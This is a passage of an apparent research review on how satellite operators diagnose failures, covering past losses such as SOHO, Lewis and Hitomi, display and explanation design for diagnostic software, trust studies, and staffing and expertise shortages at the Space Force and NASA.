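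The estimate then rose to 0.00169, or about 1 in 590. SpaceX says its operator never saw the later messages about the increase because of a bug in its on-call paging system. The operator presumably still thought the risk was low. The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that David Goldstein of SpaceX also mentioned the long holiday weekend. The company's automatic collision avoidance could not help, because SpaceX used it only on satellites in their working orbits and was lowering this one as a test.

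ESA raised Aeolus by 350 metres half an orbit before the encounter, and the satellites passed safely. The silence from SpaceX did not worry ESA, which already knew that the Starlink satellite would stay where it was. "Only one needs to take action," Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said in Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*. The arrangement was safe only as long as SpaceX did not change its plan without telling ESA.

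Krag said that nobody was at fault. Both teams understood how satellites collide, but they lacked a way to notice that a message had gone unread. SpaceX said it was still investigating the bug, but does not appear to have published its findings. It is unclear how long the pager had been failing, or whether SpaceX had another way to see the new estimate.

### The Starlink outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025, Starlink's internet service, which had more than six million users according to TechCentral, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. The best public analysis is *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, an outside firm that monitors internet services. It compared two explanations: broken satellites and a fault in the central software that directs traffic through the network. Broken satellites would have caused a rolling disruption, with a cycle of 91 to 95 minutes, as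 faulty ones passed overhead and working ones replaced them. Instead, service failed everywhere at once and stayed down for longer than one orbit, which pointed to the central software.

ThousandEyes had suggested a software or configuration problem within about an hour of the recovery. SpaceX's brief account supports this. Michael Nicolls, a vice president at Starlink, blamed the outage on the failure of internal software services that run the core network and promised to find the root cause, ISPreview reported. SpaceX later told resellers that an upgrade to ground computers had gone wrong when a rare combination of events overloaded them, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Blames Starlink’s Longest-Ever Outage on Network Upgrade* (2025).

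The people who diagnosed this unusual failure were right, although they did not have to repair anything. They could tell the two explanations apart because each predicted a different pattern and they had measurements from many countries. An operator looking at one region would have had much less evidence.

SpaceX appears not to have published a full investigation, so nobody outside the company can say what its operators saw first, whether they suspected the upgrade at once, how they restored the service or whether they needed help from the upgrade's developers. Even less is known about a disruption on 3 September 2026. Born (2026), in *Starlink-Störung zum 3. September 2026?*, describes users losing service for several hours, including at two of one company's nine sites, but gives no cause. Neither outage is evidence that operators misread a failure.

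### Was ignorance the problem?

Ignorance, haste, poor testing and thin staffing all played a part in the three losses.

| | SOHO | Lewis | Hitomi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The person who changed the sequence did not know that it had to re-enable Gyro A's restart | The designers did not realise that unequal thrusters could spin the satellite | The employee did not know that negative values had to become positive |
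| Haste | The team began recovery within hours of each safe mode | The crew prepared the last commands under extreme time pressure | The support company added the new settings to an already busy day |
| Poor testing | Nobody independent reviewed the changed sequence | The simulation left out the imbalance | Nobody ran the new settings through the simulator |
| Thin staffing | The team had no extra people for a crowded schedule | The only crew was resting when the spin began | Nobody monitored telemetry from the overseas passes |

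More patience, with nothing else changed, would probably have saved SOHO, because the decisive check was already in the script. But safe mode was relying on a stopped gyroscope and might not have lasted the full 48 hours, although it had kept SOHO facing the Sun for three hours after the first alarm.

More staff might not have saved Lewis. A second crew would have noticed the spin earlier, while the battery had more charge. But to stop it for good, they would have had to work out that safe mode was the cause. The obvious response, putting the satellite back into safe mode, would have started the same process again. Better testing would have been a more reliable safeguard. The simulation closely reproduced the loss of control when investigators added the thruster imbalance to it.

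Hitomi's operators could have made a similar mistake. If they had been watching the overseas passes, they would have had more than four hours to act. The safe mode that used reaction wheels would probably have reset the bad estimate and saved the satellite, but the one that used thrusters would have destroyed it sooner. Operators who did not know about the wrong settings would have had no reason to avoid the thrusters. Running the simulator in February would have removed the danger, whichever mode they chose.

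Ignorance mattered most for Lewis, where the people on duty faced a failure mode that neither they nor the designers had recognised. For SOHO and Hitomi, it mattered earlier, when one person prepared a command without knowing a rule that someone else knew. SOHO's manufacturer had even e-mailed the flight team an explanation of the rule about restarting Gyro A. In both cases, an ordinary check would have made up for what that person didn't know.

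None of the reports tests whether automation had eroded the operators' skills, but the SOHO board says that newer members of the flight team had fewer chances to train than the original members and did not know the satellite well enough. That is inadequate training rather than the loss of skill through disuse that Bainbridge described.

### What accident reports cannot show

In all three losses, safe mode itself had a hidden defect. Such defects will be far more common in reports on lost satellites than in satellites generally, because a satellite with a working safe mode tends to survive its team's mistakes, and agencies don't appoint boards to investigate when nothing happens. These three cases therefore don't show that safe modes are usually defective.

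Haste is hard to judge for the same reason. Suppose satellites enter safe mode 1,000 times. Teams rush 900 of the recoveries and lose nine satellites, and they take their time over the other 100 and lose one. Nine out of ten accident reports would describe a rushed recovery, although the risk was 1% either way. To find out whether haste is dangerous, researchers would need records of the recoveries that went well. NASA's Lewis report acknowledges that it "necessarily focused on what went wrong". It says almost nothing about how the crew resolved roughly eight other anomalies in four days, though that might have been more useful to other operators.

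Hindsight also makes a diagnosis look easier than it was. Gyro A's steady zero looks suspicious to anyone who knows the gyro had stopped, but a healthy gyroscope should also read zero, after correction, when a satellite is not rolling, and SOHO normally did not roll. The team had to pick out that reading from many others late in the evening, after they had already found and fixed one real error. The wrong diagnosis seemed reasonable in those circumstances, although the board is right that the team skipped a required check.

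Investigators may also have interests of their own. NASA and ESA officials ran the SOHO inquiry, and the manufacturer, whose engineer had helped make the wrong decision, did the detailed fault analysis. JAXA investigated itself. Both reports still severely criticise the agencies' own management, which makes them more credible than the few sentences SpaceX released about its pager and its outage.

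The three satellites also flew with fixed rules, not machine learning. Some of the lessons, such as the value of a second, independent measurement, probably also apply to machine learning systems. But fixed rules made these accidents unusually easy to reconstruct, because JAXA could find the one-degree limit that excluded the data from Hitomi's star tracker, and NASA's board could find the rule that turned off Lewis's thrusters. A neural network has no written rules, so if one had rejected the star tracker's data, investigators might never have learned why.

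## Which displays and explanations help operators understand a failure?

SOHO's team turned off the healthy gyroscope even though the telemetry already contained evidence against that decision. A screen that put the conflicting readings side by side might have prevented the mistake. If software acts before anyone looks, operators also need an explanation of what it did and why.

### What someone answering an alert needs to see

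Suppose an alert about a satellite's battery wakes an engineer at 3 a.m. The onboard software has already reacted, and the next pass starts in twenty minutes. The table shows how a display could answer the engineer's first four questions.

| Question | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The battery voltage is 0.6 volts lower than at the same point in the previous orbit. The current to heater 2 rose at 1:12. |
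| What did the automation do? | It switched to the backup heater controller at 1:20 and turned off the payload at 1:31. |
| What was its goal? | To keep the battery above 24 volts until the satellite reached sunlight at 1:50. |
| What information did it lack? | It had no readings from 1:25 to 1:29, and no sensor shows directly whether heater 2 is still on. |

The software's goal matters because the same action can point to different faults. If the software turned off the payload to save power, the shutdown is part of the battery problem. If it did so because the payload was overheating, the engineer may have two faults to deal with.

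Gaps in the software's information are the hardest part to display, because designers have to foresee what their program might be missing. Hitomi's software rejected correct star tracker data for about six hours. A one-line on-screen message reporting this would have shown the problem to anyone watching.

A display also has to leave things out. Mitchell (1983) argued that control rooms already showed more than an operator could take in, and called for displays that filter out irrelevant information and condense the rest. But designers have to decide in advance what is irrelevant. Thruster firings are normally little help in judging whether a gyroscope works, so a filtered gyroscope page would probably have left them out, yet on SOHO they were an important clue. Summaries work best for faults their designers foresaw, so for other faults operators need a quick way to compare any raw readings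 side by side.

### What Space Force users ask for

For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (2024), Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues asked future users what they would need from MACHINA, a program that schedules the US Space Force's ground telescopes. Users give it an objective, such as tracking a particular object in orbit, and it works out where and when each telescope should point. Like satellite operators, these users supervise software whose decisions they cannot observe directly.

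The researchers interviewed seven or eight people (the paper's text and its table disagree) with between nine months and 40 years of experience. Some test MACHINA for its developers, some watch for threats to important satellites, and one operates telescopes. Their main requests were:

- the reasons behind a schedule, including which objectives produced it;
- an object's history, such as its past manoeuvres, to help them recognise unusual behaviour;
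- alerts that they can set themselves, because most missed observations can wait but a few cannot;
- a preview button that plays a schedule forward, since many observations fail for reasons users cannot see;
- control over priorities and, for one operator, final approval of each schedule.

The last request arises because the software lacks some information. Interviewees pointed out that people may have heard about a political event or a commander's change of plan that MACHINA has no data on. Another user had noticed that the current system would confuse two objects if they swapped places while no telescope was observing them.

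The users who watch for threats used a whiteboard to draw the screen they wanted. It had a timeline that scrolled back to past observations and forward to planned ones, with successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Clicking on an object opened a window with its history, the telescope assigned to it and the weather there. A satellite control centre could use a similar timeline for telemetry and automatic actions, so an engineer answering an alert could scroll back to just before the trouble began.

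These interviews are good evidence of which questions come up in the job, but not of which display would help people answer them, because nobody had built the screen or tested it with a fault.

### GT-IMaC: an interface that keeps operators involved

Georgia Tech researchers did run such tests in the 1990s, with working satellite controllers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Their GT-IMaC interface was meant to counter the boredom of monitoring. In a 1994 progress report, Mitchell argued that conventional screens gave operators so little to do that they stopped being engaged, so the interface should give them actions to perform, each of which should provide information. For instance, an operator could drag a critical reading across the screen to check its current state and history, or drag a value into the pass record instead of copying it by hand. Mitchell ruled out actions whose only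 purpose was to keep people busy.

Eight satellite operators tested GT-IMaC against a copy of Goddard's conventional interface, after training on both. Each monitored a simulated ground control system through eight scenarios of about ten minutes. Every scenario contained eight faults, a control task and some record keeping. According to Mitchell's 1999 final report, operators performed consistently better with GT-IMaC and made significantly fewer errors in carrying out procedures. All eight preferred it, and NASA made many of its features available to new satellite teams.

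One sentence in the final report contradicts this. It gives fault detection times as "significantly higher" and detection rates as "lower", which would mean that operators found fewer faults and took longer to do so. Mitchell most likely mixed up "times" and "rates". Swapping the two words makes the sentence agree with the rest of the passage and with the 1994 prediction that operators would detect more faults, faster. This is an inference, since neither report gives the figures. Mitchell refers readers to papers by David Thurman, who developed the interface for his master's thesis. One of them, from 1997, covers the empirical results.

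Even on the favourable reading, the experiment did not test GT-IMaC on the problem it was meant to solve. Operators faced eight faults in ten minutes, or one every 75 seconds, so they had no time to get bored. The result suggests that the interface helps busy operators notice faults and follow procedures. It does not show whether the interface keeps them alert through a quiet night, and the experiment did not measure whether they understood the causes of the faults.

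The same group tested a second aid, GT-MOCA, which combined a picture of current activities, organised lists of important messages and graphics of the system's state. According to Mitchell, the performance of an operator using it did not differ significantly from that of the usual two-person team. This does not show that they performed equally well, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. She also writes that the aid improved performance only on certain parts of the task.

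### AutoPass: controllers explain what the software did wrong

The experiment with eight SAMPEX controllers comes closer to the situation of an engineer answering an alert. The controllers reviewed recorded passes, some run by AutoPass and some by Genie. Mitchell's group told them that the passes had run unattended, possibly over the previous weekend. They had to explain each unusual event, say whether the automation was working correctly and, if it was not, suggest a repair to the software. They were much more likely to find a suitable repair when AutoPass had run the pass, and could almost never find one when Genie had.

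Mitchell attributes the difference to how the software represents its work. AutoPass organises a pass as a hierarchy of activities, based on a model of how operators do the job. If the counts of commands sent and received differ, for example, it starts the troubleshooting that an operator would normally do. A controller can therefore recognise the activity, see which larger task it belongs to and understand the software's goal. Genie followed a more rigid script.

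The result is more convincing because SAMPEX controllers had worked with Genie for years, which should have helped them understand it. But Mitchell describes the data as initial and gives no numbers, and her group had designed AutoPass. The two programs differed in how they ran a pass as well as in what they showed, so the recordings may have contained different failures, some easier to explain than others. The controllers were also explaining software failures, so the experiment did not test whether an inspectable program helps anyone diagnose a hardware fault such as a failing battery.

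### Do more detailed explanations improve diagnosis?

In an experiment reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft anomalies with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. In one session Daphne described the likelihood of each cause in words, and in the other it gave numbers and a detailed justification. Both sessions included some cases where the diagnosis was fairly certain and some where it was not.

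Participants did significantly worse when uncertainty was high, and the detailed explanations helped most in those cases. This makes sense, because a justification can show which reading would distinguish two similarly likely causes, but it adds little when one cause is much more likely than the others. The abstract doesn't report the size of the improvement or the participants' occupation, so the study does not establish how much working operators would gain.

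The detailed version also added numbers and reasons at once, and evidence from outside space operations suggests that the reasons may matter more. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several forms of explanation, and no explanation, in an experiment with 286 people. It highlights the shortcomings of confidence scores and the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the software to reach another conclusion. For the battery, a counterfactual might be: "If the charging current had been normal, the diagnosis would have been a stuck heater instead of a weak solar panel." With this explanation, unlike a score of "87% confident", the engineer knows which reading to check.

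Adding explanations to an AI system can help or hinder the people using it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review covering many kinds of AI, examined 20 papers on explainability. In some, explanations increased trust and reliance, especially when heatmaps showed which parts of an image had influenced the software. In others, they failed to raise trust, slowed people down, or added to their mental load, particularly when several types of explanation appeared together. The delay could matter to satellite operators, because two minutes of reading takes up a fifth of a ten-minute pass. However, an engineer can read most explanations between passes if the software has sent them down in time.

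Experience may also change what people want from an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. It cites earlier research in which experienced users began with less trust and demanded clearer explanations. If satellite operators are similar, experiments with students will overstate how readily operators in a control centre would accept an explanation.

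### Making a neural network's alarm readable

Daphne gave reasons in terms a person could follow. A neural anomaly detector normally produces only a score, so the operator can see that the telemetry looks unusual but not in what way. Capelli and colleagues developed a way to add this information to their detector for reaction wheels. The detector calculates the added information, which they call a peephole, only after it has raised an alarm.

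1. The detector takes 16 successive readings from 16 telemetry channels, four for each of the four wheels. Its network compresses them into 256 numbers.
2. The method examines the layer of the network that does this compression. It identifies the 50 patterns in the layer's input that most affect its output, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition, and measures how strongly each is present. This gives a list of 50 numbers, *v*.
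3. Beforehand, a clustering program has sorted many such lists into 50 groups of similar ones. The method now calculates *d*ⱼ, the probability that the new list belongs to group *j*.
4. Engineers have also run labelled examples through the detector, such as a sudden spike or a constant offset, and counted how often each type landed in each group. The share of group *j* that has label *i* is *U*ᵢⱼ.
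5. The probability of each label is the average of its shares, weighted by how well the new list fits each group: *p*ᵢ = Σⱼ *U*ᵢⱼ*d*ⱼ.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two groups, and the new list belongs to the first with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.2. Offsets made up 90% of the labelled examples in the first group and 30% in the second, and the rest were noise. The probability of an offset is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which leaves 0.22 for noise. The operator would see "probably an offset" alongside the alarm. If the labels are wheels instead of shapes, the same calculation estimates which wheel is at fault.

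When Capelli and colleagues disturbed all 16 channels, the method usually recognised the shape of the disturbance, although it partly confused changes in the signal's frequency content with noise and steps. It did less well when they disturbed only one wheel. It also labelled one real anomaly that experts had found in the data as an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry.

Finding the faulty wheel was harder. The method identified it easily for spikes and noise, but for the other three fault types it was strongly biased towards the first wheel. Capelli and colleagues present this as a useful discovery about the detector's own bias, but it would be a hazard for an operator. If a satellite needs three of its four wheels and the third is failing, but the display identifies the first as faulty, an operator who switches off the first wheel leaves the satellite dependent on the failing one.

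A peephole shows the shape of a disturbance, but people still have to find its cause. For example, an offset in a wheel's motor current could come from extra friction in a bearing or from a sensor that has started to read high.

The formula also hides unfamiliar faults, because it divides 100% among the five labelled types even if the disturbance resembles none of them. Engineers could reduce the problem by also displaying how well the new list fits each group, which the clustering step already calculates before it scales the probabilities. If the list fit none of them well, the operator would know to ignore the label.

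A simpler display breaks the anomaly score down to show how much each channel contributed. If 80% of the error comes from the third wheel's motor current, an operator can reasonably start looking there. Capelli and colleagues do not compare peepholes with this display, and they tested neither with people, so it is unclear whether peepholes would help an operator more.

### Liking, trusting and diagnosing correctly

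Users can like an explanation, or trust the system more because of it, without diagnosing more faults correctly. Developers still often present liking or trust as evidence that an explanation succeeded. With GT-IMaC, all eight operators preferred it and their performance apparently improved too.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in a task with a human on the loop. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Their average age was about 26, and most had or were working towards a bachelor's degree. The paper does not describe them as operators, and the satellites never failed. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds, and participants could accept them or look at three pieces of data and the system's stated confidence.

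Over four sessions on different days, each participant worked with four versions of the system. Each version was right either 67% or 84% of the time and used either terse, robotic language or natural language. The researchers varied accuracy to influence trust based on reasoning, and language to influence trust based on feeling. They also varied whether the system's stated confidence matched its reliability. Participants did not know how reliable each version was.

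The model was designed to predict how much trust participants would report, using their heart activity, breathing, sweating, brain activity, eye movements, clicks and answers to background surveys. It accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust on trials left out of its training data. However, it had been trained on other trials from the same twelve people, and Rindfuss and colleagues say future work should test it on new participants.

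A control centre could use such a model to detect that an operator's trust had risen, but not to judge whether that trust was justified. Someone who accepts every answer will be wrong about one time in three with the 67% version and one time in six with the 84% version. If natural language makes people trust the 67% version as much as the 84% one, it has made them worse at judging the system, even if they find the language pleasant.

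Misplaced trust can therefore reduce the number of correct diagnoses even when an explanation seems to work. For example, a program might diagnose 100 faults and get 80 right. For each fault, the operator either accepts the program's answer or rejects it and investigates, finding the correct diagnosis 60% of the time.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Faults the operator investigates | Correct diagnoses in the end |
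|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 20 | 82 |
| Persuasive | 78 | 18 | 4 | About 80 |
| Exposes errors | 78 | 4 | 18 | About 89 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 96 answers instead of 80, so a trust questionnaire would probably show a large increase in trust. But the operator makes slightly fewer correct diagnoses and accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers. The explanation that exposes errors produces the best diagnoses but raises acceptance only from 80 to 82, so a study that measured only trust might show hardly any effect.

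These figures are invented, and the experiments described here do not show how often real explanations mislead satellite operators. The risk is plausible because it is easier to produce a persuasive explanation than one that exposes errors. A program can justify a wrong answer with the same faulty reading that produced it, and a language model can make the justification fluent. An explanation that exposes an error has to point to something the operator can check independently, such as a second sensor or the command log.

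Researchers can detect misplaced trust if they measure trust and performance separately. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulator study, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, which also had separate measures of workload, situation awareness and preference. A test for satellite operators would need enough cases in which the software is wrong. If a diagnostic program is right 95% of the time, a session of 40 ordinary faults will contain about two wrong answers, too few to show whether an explanation helps people catch them. The experimenters would have to add wrong diagnoses on purpose.

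## Who has the knowledge that operators lack?

An engineer answering an alert can see on a good display that the current to heater 2 rose at 1:12. To act on that, the engineer also needs to know how long the equipment beside the heater can go without heating, what else draws power from the same circuit and whether the heater has done this before. One person rarely knows all of this. The table gives an invented but typical example of who knows what.

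| Person | What they might know about heater 2 |
|---|---|
| Operator | Its usual current at this point in the orbit, and the procedure to follow if the reading is wrong |
| Engineer at the operating organisation | How the heater affects the battery, and what happened the last time the team switched it off |
| Designer at the manufacturer | How cold the equipment can safely get, and what the calculation assumed |
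| Test team at the manufacturer | That the heater's switch sometimes stuck in the factory, and how to free it |

A similar division caused trouble on Lewis, where the operators lacked the factory team's experience with the data recorder, and on SOHO, where the manufacturer's engineer could not read the command sequences.

### Five to six months of training

Fox and colleagues reported that in 2001 the US Air Force chose its satellite operators from new recruits by aptitude test, trained them for five to six months and generally did not require a degree. (An appendix to the study splits the training time differently, into several weeks of technical school and about five months on the job.) Most NASA operators, by contrast, had a degree from a programme specialising in spacecraft operations.

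In the Air Force's squadrons, each operator had a narrow area of responsibility. When something went wrong, they called a specialist, who might be anywhere on the base and was sometimes impossible to find. Operators at the Colorado test centre had more authority, and could extend it by earning higher certification levels through on-the-job training. They left the engineer a note about minor problems above their level. If a problem was serious, they asked the engineer to come in, or telephoned at night. They kept these calls vague to avoid a security breach, which must have made it hard to diagnose problems.

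The colours on the screens marked only symptoms, so operators wanted more guidance on where a problem came from. They could often repair faults in the control centre's own equipment, or work around them with other equipment, but they needed experience to recognise what had failed. This skill may be especially important because, for one family of small NASA satellites, more than half of the recorded events happened on the ground.

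Fox and colleagues built a prototype to speed up operators' calls for help. In one scenario, an operator reports a fluctuating voltage, an engineer runs a model and enters a diagnosis, and a flight director approves the recommendation after an online discussion. The engineer learns of the problem sooner, but the operator still depends on the engineer to diagnose it.

The study covers a single test centre. Most of the operators there were contractors who had once served in the squadrons, so the account of squadron life is based largely on their memories. The study gives no figures for how often operators had to call an engineer or how long they waited.

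### The Space Force in 2025 and 2026

The US Space Force, founded in December 2019 largely from the Air Force's space command, has since taken over this work. Its first course for enlisted operators lasts 75 days (*533d Training Squadron*, a web page of STARCOM, the service's training command). An earlier class took 15 weeks, according to DVIDS, a US military news service, which is the same length if students train five days a week. LeRoi (2026) reports in *533rd Training Squadron Guardian Students Graduate at Vandenberg SFB* that about 450 people graduate from the squadron each year and that the course teaches the fundamentals of space operations and warfare. Fifteen weeks is less than the five to six months of 2002, but the older figure may include training in the squadron.

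New officers train for longer and more broadly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Marks ‘Transition Point’ with New Officer Training Course* describes 26 days of basics, nine months divided between space operations, intelligence and cyber, and a three-week final exercise. If the three subjects get equal time, an officer studies space operations for about three months. Neither course is likely to teach much about a particular satellite's quirks, so newcomers have to learn them from the people already flying it.

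Those people are in short supply. *Space Force* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that in fiscal year 2025 the service had filled only 75% of the posts it considered necessary. Officials calculated that 14% of its civilian employees had left under incentives such as deferred resignation and retirement. They told the auditors that civilians provide continuity and specialised expertise, and that extra military staff could not fully replace them.

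The proportion of newcomers is also about to rise. *US Space Force to add 10,000 guardians in next 5 years* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Space Force had 9,985 uniformed members in 2025 and plans to add 10,000 within five years. If it does, about half of its uniformed members will have served for less than five years, even if nobody leaves. Some will bring long experience from elsewhere. One recent graduate of the officers' course had spent more than 22 years in the Marine Corps, according to the Space Force's *Guardians complete Officer Training Course, ready to support the joint force*, but a Marine career does not normally teach anyone to diagnose a satellite. GAO doubts that the service can train so many people, because it already lacks instructors and buildings.

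The Space Force also relies heavily on contractors. GAO puts their number at about 17,100 full-time equivalents, compared with 15,392 military and civilian members of the service. Officials roughly estimated the contractor figure by dividing spending by working hours, and it covers all kinds of work, not just satellite control. The service does not accurately track what its contractors do, and its contracts typically don't specify the number of staff. It would therefore struggle to say how much of the knowledge needed to diagnose a failing satellite is held by contractors. If the one contractor who understands a certain battery changes jobs, the company could still meet its contract, and the Space Force might not notice the loss until the battery failed.

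Units now rotate through three phases, called Prepare, Ready and Commit, so that crews get time away from daily operations to train. This could help with diagnosis, because crews can rehearse failures they would seldom see on an ordinary day. But a crew returning to duty has to learn from records or colleagues what its satellites did in the meantime. Rotation also takes more people. An internal review in 2023 found the service nearly 2,000 military staff short for the scheme, though a later reassessment cut the estimated shortfall to several hundred. GAO does not examine whether rotation makes crews better or worse at handling anomalies.

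Commercial operators divide knowledge between organisations too, as the POES contractors did with their spacecraft engineers and ground stations.

### Solved anomalies that looked new

Mitchell reported in 1999 that operator turnover at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had "quickly changed from twenty-five years to under twelve months", though she gives no data for these figures. An operator who stays for 25 years can remember the whole of a ten-year mission. If operators leave within a year, the same mission goes through at least ten sets of them, and the last set knows about the earlier years only from what previous operators wrote down or passed on.

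Goddard's teams kept paper records of past anomalies on clipboards in a separate support room, filed by date. An operator in the middle of a pass would have had to leave the console to search them and know roughly when the earlier fault had happened. As a result, many anomalies that the team had already solved looked new.

Budgets made this worse, because NASA wanted to cut operating costs by 70% once a satellite had outlived its original funding. SAMPEX, which NASA first funded for 18 months, was still returning data in 1999, seven years after launch. A satellite could therefore lose experienced staff as its parts began to wear out.

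Mitchell's group built a program called GT-FIXIT to bring the records into the control room. It used case-based reasoning, which means solving a problem by finding a similar old one and adapting the solution:

1. Each past anomaly becomes a case in a database, with the team's experience of handling it.
2. The database groups similar cases into classes, so that an operator can recognise the general kind of problem before reading about individual incidents.
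3. A model of how operators do their work determines the index terms, so a search can start from what an operator would be looking at.
4. The operator compares the present situation with the cases found and decides whether it is a repeat or a variant of one of them.

Eight two-person teams tested GT-FIXIT on a simulated ground control system for SAMPEX. Each team paired a certified NASA controller with an assistant of the experimenters, who played a colleague. Each team worked through eight scenarios, facing four kinds of fault once with GT-FIXIT and once with the usual control-room tools. GT-FIXIT significantly improved all six measures of performance. The teams detected anomalies sooner, took less time to recognise them as repeats or variants and to choose a response, and got the diagnosis and the response right more often.

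This is among the better evidence on helping satellite operators, because working controllers took part and the researchers measured correct diagnoses instead of opinions. But Mitchell does not report how large the improvements were. The comparison was with paper kept in another room, which is easy to improve on, so a plain searchable list might have produced much of the gain. The test faults also appear to have resembled cases already in the database, so the results do not show how GT-FIXIT would affect a team facing a new kind of fault.

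An old case could even mislead such a team. Two different faults can produce the same symptoms, and a program that retrieves the wrong one makes it more believable because it has happened before. People can make this mistake without a program, as SOHO's team may have done when they blamed Gyro B after its earlier false alarm. A case record would be safer if it also listed the observation that confirmed the diagnosis, so that the next operator could repeat the check.

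ESA's search tool DrMUST avoids some of the paperwork. It can find when a voltage last behaved in a similar way, but operators still need someone to have recorded the cause.

### What nobody writes down

Some diagnostic knowledge is never written down. *The Human Contribution to Resilience in Space Operations* (Peldszus, 2014) reports on a study at ESA's control centre, ESOC, with about 260 hours of observation across nine missions. Peldszus found that experienced members of the control teams develop a "deep understanding" of their system, from the control software's code to the needs of each user group. They express it as a hunch, a gut feeling or an analogy. They gain it through simulations and experience, including repairing the system or getting more out of it than its designers intended.

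According to Peldszus, teams use hunches to decide where to begin, especially when time is short, and then carry out a formal, highly structured investigation. In terms of Bayes' rule, the hunch sets the starting odds, which the team updates as it runs tests.

An engineer's hunch can save hours of testing. Suppose one of six units is draining the battery, and the only test is to switch off one unit and watch the voltage for a 90-minute orbit. A team that tests the units in random order needs about five hours on average, while an engineer who suspects the right unit first needs an hour and a half. If the hunch is wrong, the team loses only one orbit, as long as it still runs the test.

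This kind of understanding is hard to acquire with satellites. Only some of the operators at ESOC had seen their spacecraft before launch, and Peldszus calls the work "highly abstract, opaque, non-experiential". Some of the equipment is made up of "black boxes" that only experts understand. Teams compensate by using physical models of the spacecraft, from simple mock-ups to full-scale working copies. Her presentation shows that teams use and value hunches. It does not report how often the hunches were right, so it cannot show how much they improve diagnosis.

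Interviews capture only part of what experts know. Mitchell says operators' knowledge is often tacit and closely tied to its context, and describes a program called Apprentice that was meant to collect it by monitoring them at work. Apprentice would predict what operators would do next and save every situation in which they did something else. The operators could later replay the situation, work out why the prediction was wrong and correct the program's model. As of 1999, her group had not tested it. Even if it worked, it could learn only from events that occurred while it was monitoring, and these might not include the rare failures for which a control centre most needs an expert.

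### Two hundred expert hours, or a thousand

Imagine a company whose 400 satellites have a total of 100 anomalies a month. Operators and software deal with 90. The other ten each take an expert 20 hours, or 200 hours in all. Two experts who each work 160 hours a month can do this and have 120 hours left between them for other work.

For this company, depending on experts is a sensible way to specialise. If ten operators shared the hard cases, each would see about 12 a year. Two experts see 60 each, so they stay in better practice, and the company has to train only two people to that depth.

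Then a faulty software update reaches 40 of the satellites, and all 40 go into safe mode. If the company treats them as 40 separate cases, they take 800 hours on top of the usual 200, and the total of 1,000 hours is more than three months' work for the two experts. If somebody recognises that all 40 have the same fault, the diagnosis takes about 20 hours and the month's total is 220.

An operator may be the person best placed to recognise that a software update has caused failures on several satellites. An expert looking at one satellite's telemetry sees a single puzzling failure, and if three shifts of operators send the cases to different experts, each expert may see only a few. An operator who can see all the cases together can notice, without knowing how satellites are designed, that every affected satellite received the same update and that the trouble started soon afterwards. To make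 that connection, the operator needs case records that show which software each satellite is running.

Treating the cases as one carries a smaller risk. Perhaps 38 satellites have the software fault and two have failing batteries with similar symptoms. If the company corrects the software and closes all 40 cases, it will miss the batteries. Checking each satellite for 15 minutes after the correction would take ten hours, far less than the 780 hours saved.

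The example also shows why average workload is a poor guide to how many experts a fleet needs. Forty satellites that run the same software can fail within minutes of each other, whereas unrelated faults would rarely affect that many in the same week.

### When dependence becomes dangerous

A satellite in a reliable safe mode can wait for an expert, but one without it may be lost before an expert is free. If the 40 satellites in the example could survive for only 48 hours, two experts working 12 hours a day would have 48 working hours between them, enough to diagnose two satellites and leave 38 waiting. Lewis had even less time, and an expert on call would have had to recognise almost immediately that its safe mode was unstable.

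Losing contact with an expert affects a team much as losing contact with the satellite does. Alerting software such as SERS would have helped the squadron operators who could not find their specialists, but it cannot help if the only qualified person is on a flight or works for a manufacturer whose support contract has expired.

The worst case is a satellite whose design nobody understands any more, because more time, better communications and extra staff cannot help an organisation reach experts when there are none. This is likely with old satellites, since some missions last more than ten years and designers move to other projects or retire. SOHO's rescuers could draw on specialists from its manufacturer, but a team without such people would have to work out the design from documents while the satellite was failing. An organisation can lose knowledge of a design without noticing for years,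 because routine passes do not require it.

### Four astronauts in place of 80 experts

Astronauts are the extreme case of people who cannot wait for an expert. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues count more than 80 specialists on the ground, at 22 kinds of console, ready to respond when something breaks on the International Space Station. Together they have over 600 years of experience at those consoles, or about seven and a half years each. If they each left within 12 months of starting, as operators at Goddard did in the 1990s, a team of 80 would have less than 80 years of experience in total.

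A crew of about four on the way to Mars would have to do the urgent part of this work alone, because a message could take up to 20 minutes each way. From 2002 to 2019, the space station had 18 equipment failures that needed urgent diagnosis, or about one a year. If failures occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a seven-month flight would be about 44%, though a new spacecraft could fail more or less often.

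*Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, imagines a real space station failure happening on the way to Mars, to find out which tasks could not wait. In December 2013 a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down because the loop had become too cold, which left roughly half of the equipment at risk of overheating. Ground controllers began to restart the pump within minutes. Half an hour later they realised that a valve was not responding properly to commands, and engineers began to study its history and manufacturing data, which were available only on the ground. Astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

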